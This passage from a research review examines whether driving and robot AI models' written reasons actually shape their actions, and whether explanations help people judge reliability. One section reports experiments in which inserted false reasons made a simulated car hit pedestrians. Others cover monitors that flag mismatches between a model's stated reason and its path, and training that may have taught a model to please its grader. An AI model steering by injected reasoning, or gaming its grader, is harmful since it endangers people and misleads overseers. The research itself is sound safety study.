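They also checked whether unedited paths went in the direction given in the text. AutoVLA's did in 187 of the 202 cases where its reason specified left or right. Alpamayo 1.5's did in only 71 of 155 and Alpamayo R1's in 59 of 121, both close to the rate expected by chance.

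The Alpamayo figures may be too pessimistic, because the test checked only whether the path ended to the left or right of where the car was initially pointing. On a road that bends right, a car can move left within its lane and still finish to the right. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) gives an example in which Alpamayo 1.5 correctly moved left around a rubbish bin, but its path ended 6.58 metres to the right because of the bend.

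AutoVLA's high score is also weak evidence that its words determined its path. The two usually matched, but changing the words' meaning had little effect on the path. The model could have produced each separately from the images.

### Making a car crash by changing its reason

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (2026) found a much stronger link in Alpamayo 1.5. They replaced the model's reasons while it drove on empty roads in the CARLA simulator. A false reason about a pedestrian shortened the path it planned for the next two seconds by an average of 0.35 metres, and one about a car by 0.39 metres. A reason to accelerate lengthened the path by 0.08 metres. When they reinserted the model's own sentence as a control, the path did not change.

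The effect of false braking reasons built up as the car drove. After 5.9 seconds of repeated warnings about another car that did not exist, the car had travelled 20 metres less than usual, a difference of about a third of the whole route. Repeated instructions to accelerate had no clear effect on how far it went.

The team then put obstacles in the simulated road and repeatedly inserted the false reason that the road was clear. The model always stopped when it generated its own reasons. With the false reason, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and another in the middle of the road in three out of four. The false reason had no effect when a stopped car blocked the lane. So the inserted reason could override the images when an obstacle was easy to miss, but not when it filled the view.

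ORION behaved differently. Inserting one of its own braking reasons shortened its planned path at 82% of steps, but inserting the same words in random order did so at 81%, and repeating the single word "depicts" did so at 90%. ORION was reacting to patterns in the text unrelated to its meaning, which agrees with what Manalu and colleagues found.

Yet ORION's stated intentions matched its changes of speed more often than Alpamayo 1.5's did, partly because Alpamayo tended to brake early and then keep writing that it should slow down when it had almost stopped. An observer who only compared words with movements would have picked ORION as the more faithful model.

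Nguyen and colleagues point out that faithfulness carries a risk, because when the stated reason controls the car, a mistake in the reason can cause a crash. A car whose stated reasons don't affect its driving avoids this risk but can't explain itself reliably.

### Why the tests disagree

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result for Alpamayo 1.5 in *CausalDriveBench*. They took a scene in which the car was accelerating through a green light and replaced its reason with five contradictory ones: an approaching pedestrian, a red light, and instructions to accelerate, turn left and turn right. The path barely changed, and they call the reasoning ornamental.

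This was only one scene, with a clear road ahead. The path also stayed the same when the researchers hid the camera images and the car's past motion, which is surprising because a model without those inputs should depend more on its sentence. The inserted sentences may never have properly reached the component that draws the path. The method did work on another model in the test, OpenREAD, which responded to the sentences once the images were hidden. For Alpamayo 1.5, the experiment cannot show whether the model ignores its reasons or the insertion failed.

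The other disagreement is partly about what to compare the effect with. Manalu and colleagues found that changes of meaning moved Alpamayo 1.5's path by about 0.5 to 0.6 metres, averaged over 6.4 seconds. Nguyen and colleagues found effects of 0.35 to 0.39 metres at two seconds. The distances are broadly similar, but one team compared its result with driving blind and called the link weak, while the other compared its result with the normal variation between steps and called the link strong.

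NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on real camera footage, so CARLA's artificial images probably weakened its vision and made it rely more on the text. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat their effect sizes as upper limits.

Both teams found weaker effects in Alpamayo R1 than in the newer Alpamayo 1.5. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to the newer model's reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good outputs. But Manalu and colleagues write that Alpamayo R1 had no reinforcement learning, while Yu and colleagues write that it did. They may be describing different versions.

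### Do the models understand what causes what?

Most of Chembu and colleagues' benchmark tests knowledge. Suppose a car drives through a green light while a pedestrian waits at the kerb and a van is parked nearby. The light affects the car now, the pedestrian would affect it if they stepped out, and the van is irrelevant. The benchmark contains 7,285 questions about such differences, including whether the car would still have gone if the light had been red.

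The team tested ten driving models and three general models. Cosmos-Reason-2, a general model, scored highest at 70.6%, while random guessing would score 45.8%. Four driving models did worse than guessing, including Alpamayo 1.5 at 36.9%. Some low scores partly reflect formatting, because the team marked unreadable answers as wrong.

Models that answered the questions well did not necessarily drive well. Across the 13 models, the correlation between accuracy on the questions and error in the planned path was −0.1, or practically none. UniDrive-VLA planned the most accurate paths but came seventh on the questions. The two skills therefore vary separately between models, but this comparison cannot show whether a particular model uses the reasons it states to decide how to drive.

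The researchers also described a change to the scene, such as a light turning red, and asked for a new path. ORION gave practically the same path in 98.7% of cases. WiseAD, the best model on this test, changed its path appropriately in only 49% of cases.

### When the reason and the path change together

*Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) reports an association between changes in the reason Alpamayo R1 gives and changes in its path. The researchers added camera noise, fog, darkness or glare to 1,996 real driving scenes, which gave 15,968 pairs of clean and degraded scenes. The path changed by 4.1 metres on average when the reason stayed exactly the same, and by 21.8 metres, or 5.3 times as much, when the reason changed.

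These distances appear to combine the deviations at all 64 points on the path by squaring them, adding them up and taking the square root. They do not mean that the car would be 21.8 metres off course. If they were calculated this way, 21.8 metres corresponds to a typical deviation of about 2.7 metres per point, and 4.1 metres to about 0.5.

The association also does not show that the change in the stated reason altered the car's path. If fog hides the vehicle in front, the model may both write "the road is clear" and produce a faster path because of the fog. A researcher could test this by keeping the foggy image but restoring the original sentence. If the path stayed wrong, the fog would have changed it independently of the sentence. Priyadershi and Frtunikj themselves call the link correlational.

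The one direct intervention was to stop the model from writing reasons. Its average path error was 11.8% lower when it wrote them than when it didn't. Writing a reason may therefore help the model drive, but it could do so by giving the network more computation, whether or not the stated reason is the true cause of the action.

A change in the stated reason could still be a useful alarm. Under mild noise, it caught 79% of large changes in the path and gave a false alarm in only 4% of the other cases. Under the heaviest noise, it caught 63% of large changes and gave a false alarm in 27% of the other cases. But the test compares each degraded image with a clean one, which a car in real fog would not have.

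### Checking each path against its stated reason

A car could instead compare its path with the reason it has just written. Yu and colleagues tested this with 150 pairs of reasons and paths from Alpamayo 1.5. They first checked whether each reason matched the scene, was safe to follow and was logically coherent. A third of the reasons failed, and 43 of those 50 described the scene wrongly or without enough evidence. In one case, the model wrote that it was keeping its distance from a vehicle directly ahead, but that vehicle was in the next lane.

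The stated reasons were most dependable in routine driving. They passed in 61 of 75 lane-keeping cases but only 16 of 42 lane-change cases.

Of the 100 reliable reasons, 26 came with a path that did not carry out the stated manoeuvre. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe (27%), compared with two of the 74 that matched (3%). A mismatch is a warning sign, although most mismatches were harmless and the numbers are small. The team chose scenes for variety, so the percentages are not estimates for ordinary roads, and one person labelled most of the pairs.

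The team then built monitors to find the mismatches automatically. The simplest converts the reason and the path into standard labels, such as "turn left", and compares them. A more flexible version uses a language model to score how well the reason matches the path's coordinates. The best version also gives the model the path's position relative to the lane, so that it does not treat following a bend as changing direction.

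The researchers scored the monitors using F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of mismatches caught, with a maximum of 1. The label-matching monitor scored 0.38. Monitors with coordinates scored 0.56 to 0.62, depending on the language model or other software doing the judging. Adding lane information raised the scores to 0.65 to 0.82. The best monitor, which used Claude Opus 5.5, caught 21 of the 26 mismatches and wrongly flagged four of the 74 consistent paths.

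When used as a safety alarm, the same monitor flagged seven of the nine unsafe paths but also 18 of the 91 safe ones. It cannot be expected to flag a dangerous path when the car is following its stated plan.

Speed is another obstacle. Alpamayo produces a new plan every tenth of a second, but one of the language models typically took 3.75 seconds to check a plan and another took 30.5. A specialised model that outputs probabilities instead of text took about a tenth of a second, though it gave more false alarms. The monitors also assume that the stated reason is reliable. In this experiment, people had checked that by hand. NVIDIA has since released a newer model, Alpamayo 2 Super, which may behave differently.

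### Training models to give more faithful reasons

Developers can reward a model for consistency during training. Foutter and colleagues compared Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning on 200 scenes. The training often improved the path even when the stated reason stayed the same or got worse, so rewarding good driving did not reliably produce better reasons.

They then trained a separate model, called Pinocchio, to look for contradictions. It checks five links: scene to description, description to justification, justification to decision, decision to path, and justification directly to path. They included the results of these checks, along with the accuracy of the path, in the reward for a driving model.

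On about 20,000 new scenes from Germany, 61.4% of the resulting outputs passed all five checks, compared with 43.4% for a model rewarded only for accurate paths and 57.5% for one rewarded for matching the reasoning of expert examples. However, average path error rose slightly, from 4.17 metres with the accuracy reward alone to 4.32 metres.

The team also used an image generator to add hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, to 66 scenes. Their model recognised the hazard and responded with a suitable path in 7.6% of these scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5, a difference of about two scenes. Both models failed in more than 90% of the scenes.

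There are two reasons for caution about the consistency scores. First, Google's Gemini model both provided the labels used to train Pinocchio and graded the final results, so the driving model may have partly learned to produce outputs that Gemini rates highly. People did broadly agree with Gemini's labels, however. Second, the five checks measure only behavioural faithfulness. As Foutter and colleagues acknowledge, a model could pass them all without using the stated reason to compute its path.

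Rewarding consistency might also make a model worse at answering causal questions. In Chembu and colleagues' comparison, Alpamayo 1.5 scored 34 percentage points lower on these questions than Cosmos-Reason-2, a general model. They suggest that NVIDIA's reward for matching reasons to paths taught Alpamayo to favour explanations of typical driving. But they compared only three models trained with reinforcement learning and did not retrain any of them, so other differences in training could be responsible.

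### Reading the network's activations

A more direct approach is to look at a network's activations, the numbers it computes between its input and its output. Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to predict something from those numbers, such as whether a pedestrian is present. If the probe succeeds, the network contains that information, but it may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the relevant activations and see whether the path changes, as they do with the written reason.

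Researchers have used the activations of vision-language-action models mainly for other purposes. Yu and colleagues cite *Progress Probes*, a 2026 monitor for robot arms that uses activations to estimate how far a task has progressed. This could help detect a failure but would not explain it. Chembu and colleagues compared Alpamayo 1.5 with Cosmos-Reason-2 layer by layer to find where the ability to answer causal questions had changed. They measured, for instance, the number of independent directions in which activations varied and how far they had drifted from those of Cosmos-Reason-2. This may help developers locate damage from training, but it concerns the model's answers, not why a vehicle made a particular turn.

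Investigators may come to need these methods more, because some driving models might leave no written reasoning to check. Tang and colleagues describe models that learn from written reasoning during training but later replace it with internal states, partly because writing takes time.

### What an investigator can infer from a stated reason

If a robot or car wrote a reason before an accident, an investigator can use it as a lead. The camera recordings will show whether the objects it mentions were there. If they were not, the investigator should examine the model's perception, although the component that draws the path may have used the images correctly. Confident wording is not evidence that the reason is accurate, since Priyadershi and Frtunikj found that Alpamayo R1 wrote phrases such as "the lane ahead is clear" just as confidently when the images were badly degraded.

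If a machine's stated reason conflicts with its movement, the reason does not adequately explain what the machine did. For example, a car that wrote "yield to the cyclist" but failed to slow down may have recognised the cyclist, but the investigator still has to find out why it kept going. If the reason and the movement agree, the reason could have caused the movement, or the same image could have produced both.

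To go further, the investigator has to run the tests on the scene in question, using the same version of the model and the recorded inputs. General results for the model are not enough, because the same false reason made Alpamayo 1.5 hit a pedestrian at the kerb but not a car blocking its lane.

At the ward door, the investigator could change "The gap is too narrow" to "The gap is wide enough". If the robot then drove through, but still stopped when the original sentence was only paraphrased, the sentence's meaning can affect its movement. The investigator could then delete the sentence. If the robot still stopped, it could stop without the sentence. The investigator could also remove the smear from the recorded image and let the model write a new reason. If the robot now drove through, the smear had contributed to the stop, and the nurse would know to wipe the lens.

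## Do explanations help people judge how reliable a machine is?

An investigator can replay a recorded scene to test whether a robot's stated reason affected its movement, but a nurse at the ward door has to decide on the spot whether to believe a robot that says the gap is too narrow. A useful explanation would lead the nurse to believe the robot more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong. Many experiments instead measure whether people say they trust the machine more, because that is easier to measure.

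### Measuring calibrated trust

Researchers can test whether people's trust in a machine matches its reliability by recording whether they accept or reject its output. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, measure overreliance as the share of wrong outputs that a person accepts. Underreliance means rejecting an output that is right.

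Suppose a robot reports at each of 100 doorways whether it can fit through, and 80 of its reports are right. A supervisor accepts or overrules each report. There are only two possible answers, so overruling a wrong report gives the right answer. The figures below are invented.

| Supervisor | Accepts when robot is right (of 80) | Accepts when robot is wrong (of 20) | Underreliance | Overreliance | Correct decisions (of 100) |
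|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 0% | 100% | 80 |
| Gets no explanations | 72 | 8 | 10% | 40% | 84 |
| Gets persuasive explanations | 77 | 16 | 4% | 80% | 81 |
| Gets explanations that are easy to check | 76 | 4 | 5% | 20% | 92 |

The supervisor with persuasive explanations accepts 93 reports and would probably express more trust than the one without explanations, who accepts 80. But the extra trust leads to three more mistakes, because this supervisor accepts five more right reports and eight more wrong ones. Counting how often people agree with the machine is not enough either. The supervisors in the second and fourth rows both accept 80 reports, which matches the robot's reliability, but one makes twice as many mistakes as the other.

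If p is the share of the machine's outputs that are right, the effect of an explanation is:

Change in accuracy = p × (rise in acceptance of right outputs) − (1 − p) × (rise in acceptance of wrong outputs)

For the persuasive explanations, the change in accuracy is 0.8 × 6.25 − 0.2 × 40 = −3 percentage points. If explanations made people accept both correct and incorrect outputs 10 points more often, accuracy would rise by 8 − 2 = 6 points, even though people had become no better at telling the two apart. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, raise this objection to earlier studies in which the AI was much more accurate than its users. They look for cases where a person and an AI together do better than either alone.

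Trust and performance can also move in opposite directions in experiments. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study that made people think before relying on an AI, for instance by delaying its explanation. According to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), when the AI was wrong, people performed best in the conditions they least liked and trusted. However, making people think also made them less likely to accept correct advice.

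A rise in reported trust, such as Winikoff found with contrastive explanations, does not show that people judge a robot's reliability more accurately. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) describes a better design for an experiment on skin images. Participants earn a bonus for accurately estimating the quality of an AI's output, so they gain nothing by simply expressing high or low trust.

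### Judging a robot by its failures

People also learn how reliable a robot is by watching it work. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used bets to measure how reliable people thought a robot was. The researchers showed 326 people online videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in a bin. Before each of three videos, participants bet $2 of their $10 payment on either the robot or a coin toss, and rated their confidence in the bet from 1 to 5. The researchers counted confidence in the robot as positive and confidence in the coin as negative, which gave a scale from −5 to 5.

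The first video showed a success, one of five failures, or a failure followed by a success. The table gives the average change in score among people who saw only a failure.

| What the robot did | Change in perceived reliability |
|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle without picking it up | −3.40 |
| Froze for 15 seconds | −2.46 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 |
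| Put a reusable flask in the bin | +0.19 |

Each group had only about 30 people, and after correction for multiple tests, the difference between the failures' effects was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.068, against a threshold of 0.05). If the pattern is real, people are quite forgiving of a robot that smoothly does the wrong thing. Of those who saw the robot throw away the flask, 42% thought it had succeeded. Such leniency would be dangerous in a hospital, where a robot that freezes delays a delivery but one that smoothly delivers the wrong medicine could harm a patient.

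After two more videos, both of successes, 310 of the 326 participants preferred the robot to the coin, with a confidence of at least 3. This was sensible, since even a robot that failed in the first video had now succeeded in two out of three. But three videos cannot show whether a robot succeeds 60% or 95% of the time, and a supervisor would treat those two robots very differently.

A robot can also acknowledge its failures. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, had 54 people each solve six puzzles with a mobile robot, which failed during three of them. It froze, put a piece in the wrong place, or failed to grip one. Each participant saw three responses to failure, in varying order. The robot ignored the failure, apologised because something "might have gone wrong", or named the fault. When the robot named a placing or gripping fault, it also corrected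 the mistake.

People's average trust in the robot fell from 6.66 out of 7 before any failure to 5.69 after the first. When the robot misplaced or failed to grip a piece, people trusted it more if it acknowledged the failure than if it ignored it. Trust was not significantly lower after a vague apology than after an exact diagnosis, even though the diagnosis came with a repair. When the robot froze, none of its responses made a significant difference to trust.

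Some of this extra trust may be justified, because a robot that notices its own failures needs less watching. But the robot failed equally often whatever it said. The researchers measured trust with a questionnaire and did not ask participants to predict the robot's next failure. Trust also did not differ significantly between people who saw the same failure three times and people who saw three different ones.

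### When a car gives the wrong reason

Explanations can also lower trust. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) showed 232 people videos of a simulated automated car. Each participant saw nine situations, such as a pedestrian crossing the road, three times each. The car drove identically and correctly every time, but its explanation changed. It might correctly say that it was braking for a pedestrian, wrongly say that it was braking for a cyclist, or say that it was merging right because of a cyclist.

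| Average rating, from 0 to 10 | Correct explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

The share of ratings in which people preferred to rely on the car instead of taking control also fell, from about 37% to 24% and then 16%.

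Participants' confidence in the driving fell even though the driving never changed, which surprised Kaufman and colleagues. Participants may have been right to lose some confidence, because a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist might later misjudge how a pedestrian will move. Yu and colleagues also found that paths were unsafe more often when they contradicted the car's stated reason. How much trust a passenger should lose depends on how closely the car's explanations are connected to its perception and steering, which passengers cannot know.

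A manufacturer could avoid this loss of trust by making its explanations vaguer. In *A Transparency Paradox?* (2024), Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues gave 39 people three rides of about four minutes each in a virtual-reality simulator. On one ride, the car gave vague explanations, calling both cars and bicycles "vehicles" and traffic lights "traffic signs". On the other two, it named exactly what it had detected, and was wrong in one of 22 explanations on one ride and 12 of 24 on the other. None of the errors affected the driving.

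With specific explanations, perceived safety was 4.93 out of 7 on the ride with one error and 3.86 on the ride with 12 errors, while anxiety rose from 2.79 to 3.93. On the ride with vague explanations, safety was 4.89 and anxiety 2.81, almost the same as on the ride with one error. The article's abstract says vague explanations made passengers feel less safe, but its statistical tests do not support this.

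Vague explanations may be better for passengers if the errors are harmless. But "vehicle ahead" is correct even when the car has mistaken a van for a bus, so a certifier who received only such explanations would miss the error.

*When2Talk* (2026), a review of research on explanations in automated vehicles, adds that people's responses depend on timing, perceived risk and culture. In both experiments above, participants rated how they felt but could not take control, so we don't know whether the explanations would have helped them intervene at the right moment.

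### Do explanations inform people or just persuade them?

Critics argue that explanations mainly persuade, because people treat a fluent explanation as a sign of competence and accept the machine's output without examining the reasons.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with 308 people who answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, links to sources, or both. The last column below averages people's accuracy when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

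| What came with the AI's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Answered correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources alone increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones. People agreed with so many wrong answers partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study.

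Participants did pay some attention to the content of the explanations. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, for example by giving population figures that did not support the conclusion. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those that had consistent ones.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o. Some also saw an explanation written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

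Neutral explanations led people to follow the AI significantly more often, but none of the explanation styles significantly changed their accuracy. An exploratory analysis suggested that much of the extra agreement came from cases where the AI was wrong. The researchers expected people to follow the AI more as the wording became more persuasive, but they did not, so the presence of an explanation may matter more than how it is worded.

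### When checking costs less than redoing the task

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people often choose to overrely on a machine because checking its output would take too much work. Explanations should therefore reduce overreliance if they make checking easy enough.

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) gives a formula for the costs involved. In a simple case, using the machine costs nothing and a check catches every mistake, after which the person redoes the task:

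Average cost of checking = cost of one check + (1 − p) × cost of doing the task yourself

Suppose a task takes 60 seconds to do alone and the machine is right 80% of the time. If its explanation takes 10 seconds to check, a person who checks it and redoes the task when the machine is wrong spends an average of 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 22 seconds. If the explanation takes 50 seconds to check, the average rises to 62 seconds, so the person would be slightly faster working alone.

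The person could also accept the output without checking. That takes no time, but one output in five will be wrong. If each mistake is as bad as losing 60 seconds, accepting without checking loses 12 seconds on average, the smallest loss of any option. If each mistake is as bad as losing five minutes, the average loss is 60 seconds, and the ten-second check is worthwhile. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) makes the related argument that people may rationally defer to an AI even when they would be more accurate themselves, because the improvement does not justify the effort.

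Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their argument in five experiments in which a total of 731 people had to find the exit of a maze. A simulated AI suggested one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. In the first experiment, half of the 340 participants also saw the AI's suggested path highlighted on the maze. The highlighting reduced overreliance in the hardest mazes (50 by 50 squares) but made no clear difference in the easy or medium ones. Directions in words, such as "left, up, right", were harder to follow and did not reduce overreliance. Raising the bonus for each correct answer from one cent to 50 cents reduced overreliance, which is consistent with their argument.

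In a smaller test, the path turned blue wherever the AI had gone through a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

These were favourable conditions, because the path always crossed a wall when the AI was wrong. A robot's explanation may not reveal its mistakes so clearly. If the robot wrongly reports that a gap is 0.7 metres, the nurse can see that the doorway is wider, but if it wrongly reports that the corridor around the corner is blocked, the nurse has to walk to the corner to find out.

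Fok and Weld reached a similar conclusion from 29 comparisons in earlier studies. In all five where they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, people and AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did as well when shown only the AI's answer and confidence score. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the studies had reported their results.

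Their argument also fits the newer experiments. In Marusich and colleagues' study, explanations did not improve accuracy, and nobody can verify from a paragraph of text that a student will pass a course. In Kim and colleagues' study, sources and contradictions gave participants something to check, and both reduced overreliance.

Task difficulty can have the opposite effect with other kinds of explanation. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) cites a 2024 study, *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*. According to the study's subtitle, explanations based on the features of each case reduced overreliance for easy decisions but not hard ones. This makes sense if the effect depends on how easy an explanation is to check. People can follow a path through a maze they could not solve, but they may need to know the answer already to judge whether an AI has considered the right features.

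People may not use checks well even when they are available. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but some overrelied on a chatbot, and some checked its answer by asking the same chatbot again.

Colleagues' habits may also affect how much people rely on AI. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates people who are influenced by seeing others use AI without checking it. In the simulation, making checks easier was not enough to solve overreliance, but making them visible to others helped. Researchers would still need to test this with real staff.

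### Confidence figures, track records and warnings

Simpler aids may help as much as an explanation. A robot could report, for example, that it is 60% sure the gap is too narrow. This is useful only if such reports are right about 60% of the time. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), participants who saw percentages for two systems gave higher trust ratings to the better one. Marusich and colleagues cite their own 2024 study, in which people made better decisions when given information about an AI's uncertainty than when given its prediction alone.

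*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) warns that neural networks often state high confidence when they are wrong. In its question-answering experiment, stated confidence did not strongly predict when people switched answers. Explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

A track record is harder to inflate if someone independent keeps it, but a supervisor cannot tell from an overall figure which outputs to doubt. Suppose the robot, which is right in 80 of its 100 reports, is right at 72 of 75 doorways in ordinary corridors but at only 8 of 25 near the lifts. With only a warning about the lifts, a supervisor could accept every report from the corridors and overrule every report from near the lifts. That would give 72 + 17 = 89 correct decisions out of 100, compared with 80 from accepting everything.

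A warning about a machine's weak spot helps only if someone has discovered the weak spot and staff take the warning seriously. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) cites a 2008 experiment by Bahner and colleagues, in which people who had experienced an aid's failures checked its advice more than people who had only heard about them. It also cites a 2019 study by Yin and colleagues, in which people who were told a system's accuracy revised their view of it after seeing how the system performed. So a hospital might do better to let nurses practise with a robot that has a dirty lens than to post a notice about dirty lenses.

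### What helps a passenger, a supervisor or an auditor

The two arguments imply different outcomes for a passenger with seconds to act. If explanations mainly persuade, a fluent one will make the passenger more likely to accept whatever the car does, including a mistake. If their value depends on how easy they are to check, an explanation will help only when the passenger can confirm it at a glance. The passenger might be able to confirm "braking for the cyclist on the left", but not "the lane ahead is clear" if a van blocks the view. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 28 metres in the two seconds it might take to hear either sentence, so the passenger may have no time to check. The experiments on passengers show that explanations can reassure or alarm them, but not that explanations help them prevent accidents.

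A nurse or remote operator may have more time, and the best evidence for explanations applies to them if the explanation contains a fact they can check much faster than they could do the task themselves. For other decisions, an accurate confidence figure or a warning about a particular place may be more useful than a reason.

An auditor with days to spare can do much more time-consuming checks than a passenger can, such as comparing a stated reason with the camera recordings and replaying the scene. By the verification-effort argument, explanations should help auditors even when they are too complex for passengers. But by the persuasion argument, a plausible explanation could still lead an auditor to stop looking for other causes. Faithfulness also matters more to an auditor. Fok and Weld consider it largely irrelevant to accepting or rejecting a single output, since the person only needs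 to know whether the output is right. But they accept that a faithful account may help people find faults in a system or predict how it will behave elsewhere.

None of these experiments tested professional auditors, and most used online volunteers or students. Participants also watched only three videos, took a few four-minute rides or solved puzzles for about half an hour, whereas a nurse who sees the same message hundreds of times may stop reading it. The evidence about robots and cars consists mainly of ratings and bets, while the best evidence on whether people accept wrong outputs comes from mazes and quiz questions.

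The machines in these experiments also failed far more often than a hospital would tolerate. If a robot's reports were wrong once in 1,000 doorways, a test with 20 doorways would have only about a 2% chance of including a mistake. To find out whether explanations still helped staff notice mistakes, researchers would need to follow them for months or introduce faults in a safe setting.

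## What should an interface show the person supervising the machine?

Suppose a remote operator is watching six hospital delivery robots on one screen, and Robot 4 is heading for a ward. The operator can let it continue, reroute it, stop it or drive it themselves. To choose well, they need to know what the robot is doing, why, and what it will do next.

These questions match the three parts of situation awareness, which are perceiving what is going on, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher, set out this account in 1995, and designers of interfaces for robots and drones have built on it since.

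### A display in three levels

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, turned the idea into a model of what a machine should reveal. Level 1 covers the machine's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning and constraints. Level 3 covers its predicted outcome and how uncertain that prediction is. The table shows what each level might add to the operator's screen as Robot 4 approaches the ward with a dirty camera lens.

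| Level | Question | What the screen adds for Robot 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is it doing? | Driving itself; 10 metres from the ward at 1 metre per second; battery at 62%; planned route drawn on the floor plan; next step, enter the ward |
| 2 | Why? | Using the main corridor because the service lift is out of order; needs a gap of 0.8 metres and measures the doorway at 0.7 |
| 3 | What will happen next? | Will probably stop at the door in 10 seconds and wait for staff; the true gap could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.1 metres; without help, the medicines will be late |

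With only the first level, the operator learns of the problem when the robot stops. The second level gives them a figure they can recognise as wrong if they know the doorway. The third gives them ten seconds' notice, and the wide range suggests a problem with the sensor.

Much of this information can be shown graphically. Chen and colleagues describe a drone display that draws a proposed route as a dashed line, which becomes solid once the operator confirms the route. In another design, the vehicles that would arrive soonest have the largest icons, and those without the right equipment are faint. An operator can see at a glance why the software has not chosen the nearest vehicle.

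An operator does not have to work through the levels in order. When time is short, a proposed action and its likely outcome may be enough, without the reasoning.

The model draws on the belief-desire-intention software described earlier. If an end-to-end network controls the robot, the second level would have to come from a sentence the network writes, and that sentence may have little effect on how the robot moves.

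### Showing who does what, and letting people change it

Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, proposed a broader model that covers the robot's purpose, current task, method of analysis and surroundings. It also covers how the robot and the people involved divide the work, and whether the person is tired or overloaded. In one of Lyons's examples, a search-and-rescue robot hovers over one spot. This is reassuring if the operator knows it is checking a victim for signs of life, but worrying if it is supposed to be flying back to base.

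Some of this information does not need to be on the screen. Lyons suggests that training can teach people what a robot is for and how it reaches decisions. The division of work should be on the screen because it changes from minute to minute, but the original three-level model did not include it. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, extended that model to include each side's responsibilities and information passing from the person to the machine.

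Other researchers start from what people need to work with a machine. *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) lists two requirements: observability, which means people can see what the machine is doing and will do next, and directability, which means they can steer it. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) lists predictability as a separate requirement. Observability and predictability roughly cover the three levels, but directability goes beyond them. A screen could show everything in the table above without giving the operator a way to tell Robot 4 that the doorway is 1.1 metres wide.

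### What the experiments found

Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed experiments on whether such displays help. They screened 1,575 papers and kept 17 studies, the oldest from 2014, all of which compared displays that revealed more with displays that revealed less. Nine were military, mostly about drones or support for ground troops. The others concerned cars, civil defence, aviation, a nuclear plant and a simple robot. Eight of the 17 used the three-level model and one used Lyons's.

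The results depended on what people had to do.

| The person's job | Studies | Performance | Situation awareness | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject the machine's proposals | 6 | Three studies found better decisions about both right and wrong proposals; effects on speed were mixed | Only one study measured it, with conflicting results | No change |
| Supervise the machine and step in when necessary | 5 | Mostly better, including faster responses and more problems detected | Better or unchanged | Mostly lower or unchanged; higher in one study |
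| Only monitor the machine | 6 | Only one study measured it and found no effect | Better in one study, but mostly unchanged | Mixed |

The six monitoring studies provide the weakest evidence because researchers have little performance to measure when people only watch, even though much real supervision consists of watching.

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) provide the most realistic evidence in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*. They tested licensed operators in a full nuclear control-room simulator. In two experiments, the displays showed what the automation was doing next to the component it controlled. Operators responded faster to faults, noticed more deviations and reported less workload. Their situation awareness improved only in the second of these experiments, when spoken messages named the failed equipment and also gave the reason for the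 failure.

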